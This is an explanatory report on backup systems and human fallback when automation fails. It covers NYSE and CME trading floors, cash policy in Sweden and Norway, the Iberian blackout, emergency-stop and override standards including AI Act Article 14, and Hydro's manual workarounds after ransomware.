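The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also sent its floor traders home in March 2020, after several people tested positive for the virus, and continued trading electronically. The closure let economists measure what the floor traders had contributed. The exchange was already largely automated, so these traders had been working alongside computers.

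*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the difference-in-differences method. It measured how trading conditions changed for stocks affected by the closure on March 23, then subtracted the change over the same period for a control group. For example, if the cost of trading rose by five cents for the affected stocks and three cents for the control group, the method would attribute two cents of the increase to the closure and three to other causes.

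The closure widened the affected stocks' spreads (the gap between the best price for buyers and the best price for sellers) and moved their prices further from the stocks' underlying value. To find out why, the economists compared two different kinds of partial reopening of the floor. They concluded that people meeting in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

The subtraction removes the pandemic's effect only if that effect was the same for both groups of stocks. That is a strong assumption for late March 2020, when prices were swinging sharply and the Federal Reserve was announcing emergency measures. NYSE-listed companies include many banks and industrial firms, while Nasdaq, the obvious source of comparable stocks without a trading floor, has more technology companies. Good matching can reduce this problem but probably can't eliminate it. The partial reopenings help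 because they happened later, in calmer markets.

*Vestigial Tails* reaches a different conclusion about the closing auction, a single large trade that sets each stock's official closing price and accounts for about 10 percent of average volume. It compares these auctions on the NYSE and Nasdaq and finds that the NYSE's improved while the floor was shut. When the floor was open, floor brokers could submit and cancel orders later than other people, so the information everyone else saw before the auction was incomplete. Yet Roesch said in University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) that the closure had harmed auction quality too. The case that human traders improve prices is therefore stronger for the rest of the day than for the close.

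The NYSE's own 2020 study concluded that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, but the exchange had an interest in that answer because the floor distinguishes it from its competitors. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* notes that the NYSE did not lose significant market share while the floor was closed. Investors evidently found trading without the floor good enough, although those trading in the closing auction had little choice, since almost all of that trading happens on the exchange where a stock is listed.

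This research measures the value of adding floor traders to a working electronic exchange, not whether people could run the market if the computers stopped. The floor partially reopened on May 26, 2020, but even if its traders improve prices, they still need the exchange's machines to handle most of the orders.

### Ten hours without CME

On the evening of November 27, 2025, CME's trading systems stopped after the cooling failed at the data center in Aurora, Illinois, that housed them (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). The temperature inside rose above 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 degrees Celsius). At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, CME told clients that its futures and options markets had halted.

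Trading in gold, oil, US government bond futures and other products stopped for about ten hours. The failure also affected palm oil trading on Malaysia's exchange. CME largely restored trading on Friday, November 28, but CME Direct, a platform brokers use to arrange and record deals, was offline for most of the day. US trading would have been light anyway because it was the day after Thanksgiving. CME had averaged more than 26 million derivatives contracts a day that October.

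CME had a backup data center near New York but chose not to switch to it because its information suggested a short outage. CyrusOne, which owned the data center that failed, later blamed human error, and CME added that the first repair attempts had made the problem worse. Bloomberg Government's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned clients of cooling trouble at 4:19 a.m. Central time, more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt. As with SkyTrain's stranded trains in Vancouver, the people in charge had a better option but did not know enough about the state of their equipment to use it.

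Traders had fewer options. Some moved business to other venues, but the head of clearing at Marex, a London brokerage, said the main products had few alternatives. Others traded government bonds directly instead of bond futures. One portfolio manager who did this found that market "noticeably thinner and wider", meaning fewer people were offering to trade and the gap between buying and selling prices was larger. Two banks could also have agreed on a private contract by telephone, but without the clearing house between them, each would have had to trust the other to pay. Many investors had to wait, including some who needed to move positions from one contract to another before the end of the month.

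The old trading pits would have been closed for almost all of the outage, which lasted from 8:41 p.m. to about breakfast time in Chicago, because they kept daytime hours. Floor traders never provided overnight trading of this kind, which developed with the electronic system.

The one pit that CME still had would have been little help even at noon. Traders there deal in options on interest-rate futures. They need the current futures price to value the options, and they trade the futures to hedge against losses on them. Almost all trading in those futures is now electronic. In January 2026, CME Group's *CME Exchange Volume Comparison Report* (2026) recorded about 428,000 SOFR futures traded by open outcry and 79.9 million traded electronically, which gave the pit roughly 0.5 percent of the volume. Without electronic trading, options traders could still have shouted prices at one another, but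 they would have had to guess the futures price and would have been unable to hedge. A pit for oil or gold would have had to start from nothing, with traders who had retired or spent years trading on a screen.

### The crowds that remain

Open outcry is nevertheless still used for large, complicated deals. In January 2026 the pit handled 13.0 million SOFR options and the electronic system handled 8.8 million. The pit's share was about 60 percent, close to its 63 percent in late 2022. CME Group (2026) reports that open outcry averaged 1.24 million contracts a day in the first quarter, up 41 percent from a year earlier, while total volume rose 22 percent. That was still only 3.4 percent of CME's total futures and options volume.

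The main reason is the number of possible combinations. If an exchange lists 800 options on the same interest rate, a customer who wants to trade several together can choose from 319,600 pairs or about 85 million sets of three. No screen can show a live price for each combination, but a broker can describe the one the customer wants aloud to a group of specialists and ask what they would charge. Terrence Belton, a former JPMorgan strategist, told BNN Bloomberg that very large trades in rarely traded options suit a voice broker for similar reasons.

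Thomas Fitch, whose company creates trading algorithms, has a less flattering explanation. Pit brokers must show a price to everyone in the pit, but the brokers who send them orders don't have to show those orders on the electronic platform. Fitch thinks this stops the platform from growing. He would gain if the pit closed, just as the floor brokers gain from keeping it open. Both explanations could be true, and the pit's share of trading is consistent with either.

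Stock options have similar floors. In 2022, traders at Cboe, a Chicago exchange, used open outcry for about 30 percent of options on the S&P 500 and 46 percent of those on Cboe's volatility index. Cboe moved to a new floor that year. Exchanges without floors have opened them too, BOX in Chicago in 2017 and MIAX in Miami in 2025, again mainly for large or complex options orders. Some of the appeal is publicity. In December 2026, Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience with Opening of New Customer Experience* (2026) announced a visitor center at Cboe's floor, built around its bell-ringing ceremony. But publicity probably doesn't explain why traders used open outcry for almost half of Cboe's volatility index options.

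The London Metal Exchange's ring, a circle of red seats where dealers call out prices, is the best-known case of a trading floor that reopened. The exchange closed the ring in March 2020 and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. Metal producers, manufacturers and smaller brokers objected, and the ring reopened that September. As a compromise, the exchange used the ring to set midday reference prices and left closing prices to the electronic market. Companies that handle physical metal often want delivery on a particular day, which creates many combinations of dates, much as interest-rate options create many combinations of contracts.

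Fewer than ten firms traded in the ring, so a crowd can be small if it gathers on schedule. The dealers traded each metal in turn in five-minute sessions, which brought all the buyers and sellers of copper together at the same time. An exchange planning for an outage could similarly hold a few short voice-trading sessions a day for its most important contracts. It would still need dealers who knew the procedure, customers willing to use it and a way to clear the trades.

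The revived floors all had such people available. The metal dealers had kept trading by telephone and screen during their 18 months away, and the new options floors could recruit brokers and market makers from existing floors. Chicago's corn futures pit has been closed for more than eleven years, and a broker who had worked there for 35 years when it shut would be hard to recruit again.

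## Keeping an older system running in parallel: cash

Chicago's trading pits closed once the traders had left, and several governments now want to stop cash from disappearing in the same way. Cash is a parallel system, meaning one that can do the job without the newer one. A shopper can pay a cashier with a banknote when the card network is down. By contrast, the driving desk on an automated metro train is part of that train and is useless if the motors fail.

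A parallel system usually needs regular use to stay in operation. Everyday customers pay for the equipment, keep staff in practice and reveal faults. When most of them leave, the older system still costs a lot to run, and the companies that operate it have good reasons to close it piece by piece.

### How cash circulates

Few countries use less cash than Sweden. Its central bank, the Riksbank, regularly asks people how they paid for their last purchase in a shop. The share who had used cash fell from 40 percent in 2010 to 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

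The banknotes they spend go around in a cycle:

1. The Riksbank issues notes from its depots.
2. Cash-transport companies carry them to banks and cash machines.
3. People withdraw the notes and spend them in shops.
4. Shops keep some as change and deposit the rest.
5. The transport companies collect, count and sort the deposits, then send the notes out again or return them to the Riksbank.

Private companies run almost everything between the depots and the customer. A transport company may drop a route when it has fewer notes to carry, and a bank may remove a cash machine that hardly anyone uses. Shops also have reasons to stop accepting cash. In a 2025 survey of 898 small businesses, the Riksbank found that one in three did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped within the past five years. Their main reason was security, followed by the time spent handling cash and the difficulty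 of depositing it.

One closure can lead to another when businesses have trouble depositing cash. Swedish deposit machines don't take coins, and their daily limits are too low for many businesses. A shop that loses its last convenient place to deposit the day's takings may stop accepting cash. Its customers then withdraw less, which makes the nearest cash machine harder to justify.

One company's reorganization disrupted much of Sweden's cash cycle in 2025. Bankomat, a cash-machine operator owned by Swedish banks, took over its own cash transport from Loomis, which had been the country's only cash-transport company for several years. Between May and September, up to 30 percent of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working.

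Even so, the banks met their legal duty to keep a withdrawal point within 25 kilometers of 99.7 percent of the population, partly because tills at ICA supermarkets count as withdrawal points. By December these tills made up 41 percent of the total, but only customers of two banks can use them, and only when the shop has enough cash. The rule also does little to protect capacity. The Riksbank points out that the banks could close 838 machines in Sweden's three largest cities and still comply, although the cities would then have far fewer machines in an emergency.

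### What cash costs when few people use it

A shrinking cash system is hard to pay for because some of its costs stay the same as the number of payments falls. Suppose the depots, vans and machines cost 1,000 million a year, in any currency, regardless of how many payments people make, and each payment adds 0.5. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Sweden.

| Payments a year | Fixed cost per payment | Added cost per payment | Total cost per payment | Total cost a year |
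|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2,000 million |
| 200 million | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1,100 million |

In this example, cash use falls by 90 percent but the total cost falls by only 45 percent. If banks and shops charged the remaining users 5.5 for each payment, many would switch to cards. If that cut the number of payments to 100 million, each would cost 10.5, giving more people a reason to stop using cash.

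Operators can reduce fixed costs over time by closing depots and machines, but that makes cash less convenient in normal times and less useful in a crisis. The alternative is to charge people who don't use cash. Split among 10 million residents, the fixed cost would come to 100 each per year. Most would be paying for a backup they might not need for years.

### Sweden requires food shops to take cash

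The Riksbank has become more active in supporting cash since 2025. Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* reported that in March of that year the bank's governor, Erik Thedéen, urged people to keep both cash and physical cards and to use them regularly. In May the bank backed a legal duty to accept cash for essential goods. By early 2026 it had opened new depots in Malmö and Sundsvall and let Bankomat and Loomis store its notes on their premises, which cuts transport costs and spreads cash around the country.

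In March 2026 the Riksbank advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) in cash per adult, in mixed denominations. It also recommended having cards from different networks and access to Swish, a Swedish mobile payment service.

Thedéen's advice to use cash regularly may matter as much as the amount he recommends keeping, because cash left in a drawer doesn't help keep cash machines in business or cashiers practiced at handling cash.

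Since July 1, 2026, Swedish grocery shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash at staffed checkouts. The reform, summarized in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, also supports other parts of the cash cycle. Banks must give consumers places to deposit cash and provide businesses with suitable services for change and daily takings.

The duty on shops to accept cash has wide exemptions. The law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), limits it to payments of up to a tenth of an official index amount, or about 5,900 kronor, and to 25 coins. A shop is exempt if accepting cash would make the premises unsafe or cost so much that the shop would have to close. It may also refuse an individual payment for any acceptable reason. The cost exemption could be a particular problem in remote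 areas, where a shop may be far from a deposit point and its customers may have few other places to buy food.

The law itself contains no penalty. The Green Party had submitted a motion to the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, asking for a plan for supervision and sanctions. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported on a grocery shop that was refusing cash despite the new rule.

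The law is also narrower than the government's Cash Inquiry had proposed. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) explains that the inquiry also wanted people to be able to pay public charges, including health care and passport fees, in cash. The Riksdag has asked the government to investigate that possibility. The Riksbank wanted the law to cover staffed petrol stations, because fuel is essential in a crisis. All the major chains with staffed stations already accept cash, so the requirement would have cost them little.

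### Norway's broader right

Norway protects cash payments in more kinds of business. *Lovvedtak 66*, a bill that the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget) passed in May 2024, gives consumers the right to pay cash wherever a business regularly sells them goods or services from its premises. The right covers hairdressers and clothes shops as well as grocers. It applies to payments of up to 20,000 kroner and excludes vending machines, unstaffed shops and premises that only a limited group can enter. Unlike the Swedish law, it has no general exemption for cost or security. The authorities can fine a business for serious or repeated violations.

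Norwegian consumers already had a right to pay cash before the new law took effect in October 2024, but the scope of that right was in dispute. According to Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash*, the central bank asked the government in 2019 to establish that shops could not remove the right through their standard terms, and to add clearer sanctions.

But the right to pay cash in a shop doesn't ensure that people can get cash. Cash has made up about 3 percent of purchases in Norwegian shops since 2020, yet the number of cash machines fell from 1,129 to 1,028 in 2025. By the end of the year, only 65 bank branches still handled cash over the counter. Norges Bank's *Retail Payment Services 2025* reports that, for the first time, people made more cash withdrawals in shops than at machines.

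Many of those shops use a service that depends on BankAxept, the national debit card system. BankAxept has a backup mode for when payment terminals lose their connection, but customers can't withdraw cash through the service in that mode. An outage that makes people want cash would therefore stop many of these shops from providing it. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) acknowledges this as a weakness. It also found that 42 percent of people had set aside cash for emergencies, with a median of 2,000 kroner among those who had.

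### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, shortly after noon, the power failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. Some areas had no electricity for about 22 hours. Many card terminals, cash machines and phone payment services stopped working for hours.

*Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) study, compiles Spanish data from the day of the blackout. Spending on physical cards fell by an estimated 41 to 42 percent in the affected areas, online spending fell by about 54 percent nationally, and overall consumption in Spain fell by about a third. These figures cover the whole day, including a normal morning, so the fall during the blackout itself was probably steeper.

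Cash spending is harder to measure because banks don't record cash purchases, so Faella and Zamora-Pérez used withdrawals from about 4,500 cash machines. Withdrawals fell sharply in the blacked-out areas, where many machines weren't working, and rose sharply in places that still had power, such as the Canary Islands. After the power returned, people on the mainland withdrew much more than usual, more than making up for the day they had missed.

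The study infers that many people had spent cash they kept at home and were replacing it. This is plausible, since an ECB survey had found that 39 percent of Spaniards kept a cash reserve. But a frightening blackout would lead people to withdraw cash even if they had spent none, as the study acknowledges. Some of the fall in card spending must also have come from shops that closed and customers who could not reach them. The data show that cards failed and that people wanted cash, but not how many purchases cash made possible. The study could not make the same comparison for Portugal, because the Portuguese data do not separate affected from unaffected regions.

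Faella and Zamora-Pérez also examine the pandemic, the Greek debt crisis and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They used earlier trends and data from countries further away to estimate how many banknotes would have gone into circulation in five euro-area countries near the war without the invasion. The estimate for the first month was about €28 million a day. The actual figure was about €38 million, or 36 percent more.

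This is good evidence that people want banknotes when they are worried, but weaker evidence that cash works as a backup when payment systems fail, because cards still worked in those countries. The difference was clearest during the pandemic. In 2020 the value of euro banknotes in circulation grew by more than €140 billion, while people used cash less for everyday purchases. People can store plenty of banknotes while their country's cash cycle weakens.

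The study compares cash to a spare tire and to the emergency stairs in a skyscraper with elevators. The ECB issues banknotes, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but the comparison fairly describes what cash is for. It understates the upkeep, because most cash machines would close after a year without customers, while stairs would still be usable after a year without use.

### Cards that work offline

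Sweden has also made its cards less dependent on a connection. Normally, a shop's payment terminal contacts the card's issuing bank, which checks the purchase before approving it. When the data link fails, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase itself, up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it on when the connection returns. The bank then takes the money from the customer's account.

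Banks, card networks and retailers agreed in October 2025 to expand offline card payments, and the expanded option has been available since July 1, 2026. It should work through interruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) says adults can use most Visa and Mastercard cards from the seven participating issuers to buy food, medicine and fuel offline.

Offline payment is a degraded mode of the card system, a planned way of running it at reduced capacity after part of it has failed. It still requires a card and a terminal with electricity, and it would not work if a software fault disabled the terminals.

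Like cash, offline payment depends on a habit that is fading. It requires a physical card and a PIN, but the share of Swedes who used a card on their phone for their last purchase in a shop doubled from 9 to 18 percent between 2023 and 2025. *Betalkortet försvinner* (Habbe, 2026) describes physical cards as disappearing just as they have gained this role in emergencies. Norges Bank advises people to insert their cards regularly, because this updates the information on the chip, including any new backup functions. Yet people inserted their card for only 5 percent of Norwegian card payments at terminals in 2025. The Riksbank and the company behind Swish began a project in 2026 to find out whether Swish could also work offline, which would help people who carry only a phone.

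If only the data connection fails, offline cards are probably a better backup than cash. Most adults already have a card, the shop doesn't need change, and customers can buy more than the notes in their wallets would cover. Cash is better when the card system itself fails, a terminal's battery runs out or one person needs to pay another. In a long blackout, customers can spend cash only at shops that are able to open, so Norges Bank advises shops to have a backup cash register, some change and a plan that staff rehearse.

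Keeping cash also makes some crimes easier, including money laundering and tax evasion. Central banks have tried to limit this while keeping cash as a backup. The Riksbank wants to ban cash purchases above 10,000 kronor in shops, and Norges Bank would accept a lower ceiling on the right to pay cash, perhaps 10,000 or 15,000 kroner. Under either limit, people could still use cash to buy the groceries and medicine they need in an emergency.

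If offline cards become more reliable, the case for subsidizing cash will weaken. Norges Bank judged in 2026 that Norway's digital backups were not yet good enough to reduce the country's reliance on cash in a crisis. A country that gave up cash too early would have to reopen depots, hire transport crews, install machines and persuade shops to take part, at about the same time. Bankomat had a far easier job in 2025, when it took over one part of a working cash system, and its machines were still disrupted for months.

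## Stopping versus taking over: what engineering standards require

Most safety rules for machines protect only the ability to stop them, whereas Sweden's and Norway's cash laws protect people's ability to carry on without a newer system. Factory machines sold in Europe generally need an emergency stop, but no general rule requires that people be able to do a machine's work when its automation fails. Such rules exist mainly where a stopped machine would still endanger someone or where rescuers need to use the machine.

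### The red button

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), from the International Organization for Standardization, is the international standard for emergency stops. A single human action, such as hitting a red button, must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override whatever else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. The machine then stays stopped until someone resets the button. The reset must not restart the machine, which needs a separate command.

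The standard also requires that people be able to use the stop without first considering what it will do. A visitor who sees a worker's sleeve caught in a roller has to reach the button but doesn't have to understand the machine. Running the machine takes much more information, as well as authority and skill, which is probably one reason so few rules require that people be able to do it.

A machine can stop in three ways, which engineers call stop categories. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines them. Suppose a robot arm is lifting a car door into place when someone steps in front of it:

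- In a category 0 stop, the arm loses power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains.
- In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps its power while it slows down along the programmed path, and loses it once it stands still.
- In a category 2 stop, the arm slows down under control and keeps its power afterwards, so it can resume quickly.

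An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. *Stop Category*, an entry in the sensor maker wenglor's glossary, rules out category 2 when there is danger, presumably because an arm that still has power could move again. Customers can choose category 0 or 1 on ABB's robots, according to the company's *Safety manual for robot*. Category 1 is gentler on the arm and its load, but it needs working motors and controls. Universal Robots uses category 0 when its arm exceeds a safety limit or develops a fault, since the controls may be the cause.

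Cutting all power can itself be dangerous. A chuck that holds metal with an electromagnet, for example, may drop it when the current stops. ISO therefore notes that some equipment, including chucks and brakes, may have to keep running after an emergency stop. The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Manual mode on a robot

Industrial robots also have manual modes, in which a person moves the arm. The main safety standard for these robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists three modes: automatic, manual at reduced speed and manual at high speed. Staff choose the mode with a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or with another access control, such as a code.

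In manual mode, a worker may stand close to the robot arm with a teach pendant, a hand-held control for programming and moving it. The pendant usually has a three-position switch called an enabling device. The arm can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person might do either. The switch only permits movement, so the worker also has to press a separate control to move the arm.

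IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes the emergency stop and a reduced-speed function as mandatory, and the enabling function as mandatory only under certain conditions. Reduced speed means at most 250 millimeters per second. At that speed, an arm that normally moves at two meters per second would take at least eight times as long to follow the same path, and a person steering it with buttons would probably be slower still. High-speed manual mode is mainly for checking a finished program.

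Manual mode lets a person override the robot to teach it a new weld or back its arm out of a car body. But it would be a poor way to keep a production line running, and the standard doesn't require that anyone be able to run one that way.

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have good reason to follow those the European Union has officially listed, because authorities presume that products meeting a listed standard also meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU listed the new robot standards in September 2026.

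### Europe's rules for autonomous machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no overlap period in which manufacturers can choose between the two. The Regulation does not cover most cars, ships, aircraft or trains.

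It requires an emergency stop on most machines, with exceptions similar to ISO's. Its rule on manual modes is weaker. If a machine has several modes that need different safety measures, it must have a lockable selector or another way to restrict who can use them. A manufacturer can comply by building a machine with only an automatic mode.

The Regulation also has new rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklift trucks. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely, and it must not run while that function is off. The supervisor can use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are available only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

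Suppose a driverless forklift stops in front of a fire exit while unloading a truck. The supervisor could use the supervisory function to move it away from the exit, but not to finish unloading. The forklift might have a separate remote-control mode with its own driver, but the Regulation does not require such a mode.

This restriction makes sense for preventing accidents. A supervisor watching a camera feed may miss someone standing behind a pallet, so the machine must perform its own safety functions even while carrying out the supervisor's commands. But it means the EU's main rule on human control of these machines limits what a person can do with them and guarantees very little.

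Another provision covers machines whose behavior changes as they learn. It must be possible "at all times to correct" such a machine to keep it safe. That could mean a person taking over, but a manufacturer could probably also meet the requirement by providing a way to change the software.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires more than a stop button. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. These people must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

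A recruiter who distrusts a hiring system's ranking can read the applications and choose someone else, so being able to override the system comes close to being able to do the work without it. But Article 14 protects people's control over individual decisions better than their ability to take back the whole job, because it does not require the company to employ enough recruiters to read every application if it has to switch the software off.

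None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law.

The same amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these must include the requirements from the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. A forklift that relies on AI for its safety functions should therefore come under similar oversight rules about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. How much those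 rules will add to the supervisor's limited powers depends on what the Commission writes.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft in flight has no emergency stop. US airworthiness rules require that each pilot of an airliner have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and that the autopilot not create a hazard if a pilot overpowers it by hand. The aircraft keeps flying after the autopilot is disengaged, so disengaging it is safe only because the pilots have controls and know how to fly.

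Some chemical reactions give off so much heat that the plant must keep cooling them until they finish. An emergency stop button that cut power to the cooling pumps could cause an explosion. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida overheated after its cooling failed, and the explosion killed four people. A safer shutdown stops the flow of new ingredients but keeps the pumps running. Likewise, if a hospital ventilator stops, a patient who can't breathe unaided may have only minutes, so a nurse has to take over with a bag squeezed by hand.

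A degraded mode can give people time before they have to take over. For example, a ventilator that loses a sensor might sound an alarm and keep delivering breaths at a fixed rate while a nurse finds another machine. But this helps only if the designers foresaw the failure and the remaining parts still work.

A degraded mode can also make people's jobs harder. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the normal stall protection. The pilots had a full set of controls and an aircraft that could still fly, but their inputs put it into a stall, and they never recovered. All 228 people aboard died. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, which fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over only when something has gone wrong.

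### When people must be able to take over

Elevators give firefighters the kind of access that the Austin fire chief wants for robotaxis. A stopped elevator is usually safe for the building, but crews may need it to carry people and equipment between floors. The North American elevator code, ASME A17.1, deals with this in two phases:

1. A smoke detector or a key switch in the lobby takes the elevator out of normal service. The car travels to a designated floor without stopping and opens its doors.
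2. A firefighter turns a key inside the car, which then responds to its own buttons and ignores calls from other floors. When it arrives, the doors stay shut until the firefighter holds down the "open" button. If the firefighter sees smoke and lets go before the doors have fully opened, they close again.

The first phase removes the elevator from public use, and the second lets a trained person run it. Recent editions of the code specify a common key, so firefighters don't need a different one for each building. Robotaxis have no common control of this kind.

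Nuclear plants need operators because a reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops. The heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and roughly half a percent a day later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, it falls from about 200 megawatts to about 15. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three melted down.

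US rules for nuclear plants require a control room from which staff can operate the reactor in normal conditions and keep it safe in an accident. A fire or toxic gas might force them to leave, so the plant must also have equipment elsewhere for shutting the reactor down promptly and keeping it safe. This equipment does not have to let staff generate electricity, but it must provide much more than an emergency stop, including instruments and controls for managing the reactor's heat.

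A ship may also need people to act after its automation fails, because a ship with its engines off can drift onto rocks or into other ships. The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships therefore recommends that crew be able to override the system, and the IMO plans to make a version mandatory in 2032. The code allows crews to work remotely, so it does not necessarily require a ship to have a bridge.

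The rules' requirements don't depend on danger alone. A metro train stuck in a tunnel can be very dangerous, yet British principles allow a driving console without requiring one. US car rules required a brake pedal mainly because regulators assumed that a car would have a driver.

### Overrides as a hazard

The main objection to manual overrides is that people can use them to cause harm. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew a normally working airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Honest mistakes are more common than deliberate harm, and a control that accepts commands over a network may also give an intruder a way in.

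Engineering standards mostly address this objection by restricting the override. The European Union requires that foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations and that controls with hazardous effects respond only to deliberate action. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. Robot standards limit the harm from mistakes by keeping the arm slow. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, the robot must also monitor its speed in reduced-speed manual mode, except in the weakest class of machines.

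People misuse stop buttons too, for example by hitting the emergency stop to switch a robot off at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, the new robot standards require a separate normal stop partly to discourage this. Standards still restrict stopping less than operating, because an unnecessary stop usually causes only some lost production.

The rules for protecting machines against intruders are less settled. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines must protect safety-critical software and record evidence of changes to it, and those with remote controls must respond only to the intended control units. In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone some of these requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that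 they are unclear and that the technical standards for meeting them would not be ready until late 2026. Manufacturers have an interest in delaying a costly rule, but the few months left after the standards are ready would give them very little time to redesign a machine.

Every restriction also makes it harder for the right person to take over. On the Germanwings flight, the reinforced cockpit door meant to keep hijackers out also kept out the captain. A lost key or forgotten code could have the same effect in a factory. These risks are a reason to test who can reach an override in an emergency, and how quickly, but they do not show that machines are safer without one. Removing the flight controls would have prevented the Germanwings crash, but it would also have left pilots unable to fly the plane whenever the automation failed.

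### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule requires of the equipment, but meeting those requirements does not guarantee that enough skilled people will be available to use it.

| Industry | Rule | Stop required? | Operation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | ISO 13850 | Yes, unless stopping would not reduce the risk | No |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218 (2025) | Yes | Slow movement only, not production |
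| Autonomous mobile machinery | EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes | No, but a supervisor may move it to safety |
| High-risk AI | AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Partly: people can override its output |
| Elevators during a fire | ASME A17.1 | Yes, by recalling the car | Yes, by firefighters |
| Nuclear plants | US control-room rules | Yes, from two places | Yes, from the main control room |
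| Airliners | US airworthiness rules | Autopilot only | Yes, by pilots |
| Autonomous cargo ships | IMO code, voluntary | Recommended, as part of intervening | Recommended, aboard or remotely |

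## Manual fallback under test: organizations during IT failures

Few rules require that people be able to do an automated system's work, so most organizations find out whether their staff can do it only when the system fails. Four cyberattacks between 2019 and 2025 tested this at an aluminum producer, a national health service, a medical laboratory company and a carmaker. At least the first three involved ransomware, which encrypts an organization's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

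The attacks tested manual fallback, in which people do by hand the work that automation used to do. The test was incomplete because such an attack typically takes away software and records but leaves the machinery intact. Workers had to do the work of the computers that organized production much more often than the work of the machines that carried it out.

### Paper orders at Hydro

Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees, lost its computer network on March 19, 2019. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that a ransomware attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, and that an employee in Hungary then took the entire network offline. Most factories could run their machines without the network, but the workers no longer knew what to make.

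At Hydro's plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, machines push hot aluminum through shaped plates called dies. The company has more than 50,000 of them, and workers normally use software to find the right one. After the attack, staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to private email accounts. Staff printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople in safety gear carried the sheets to the machines.

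Hydro published frequent output figures, so this is the best measured of the four cases. Hydro reported that Extruded Solutions, the worst-affected division, was at about 50 percent of normal capacity two days after the attack and was also using stock to supply customers. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* put the division at 70 to 80 percent. The division's Building Systems unit had only just restarted and was at 20 percent, rising to between 40 and 50 percent the next day. Hydro's other four divisions produced at close to normal levels throughout, though the company attributes this to "work-intensive workarounds".

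The percentages leave out the extra labor. Employees worked overtime and weekends, and the chief information officer thought a company whose staff were unwilling to do so might not survive. Most of Hydro had to manage without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* estimated the year's losses at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, gives documented losses of more than 800 million.

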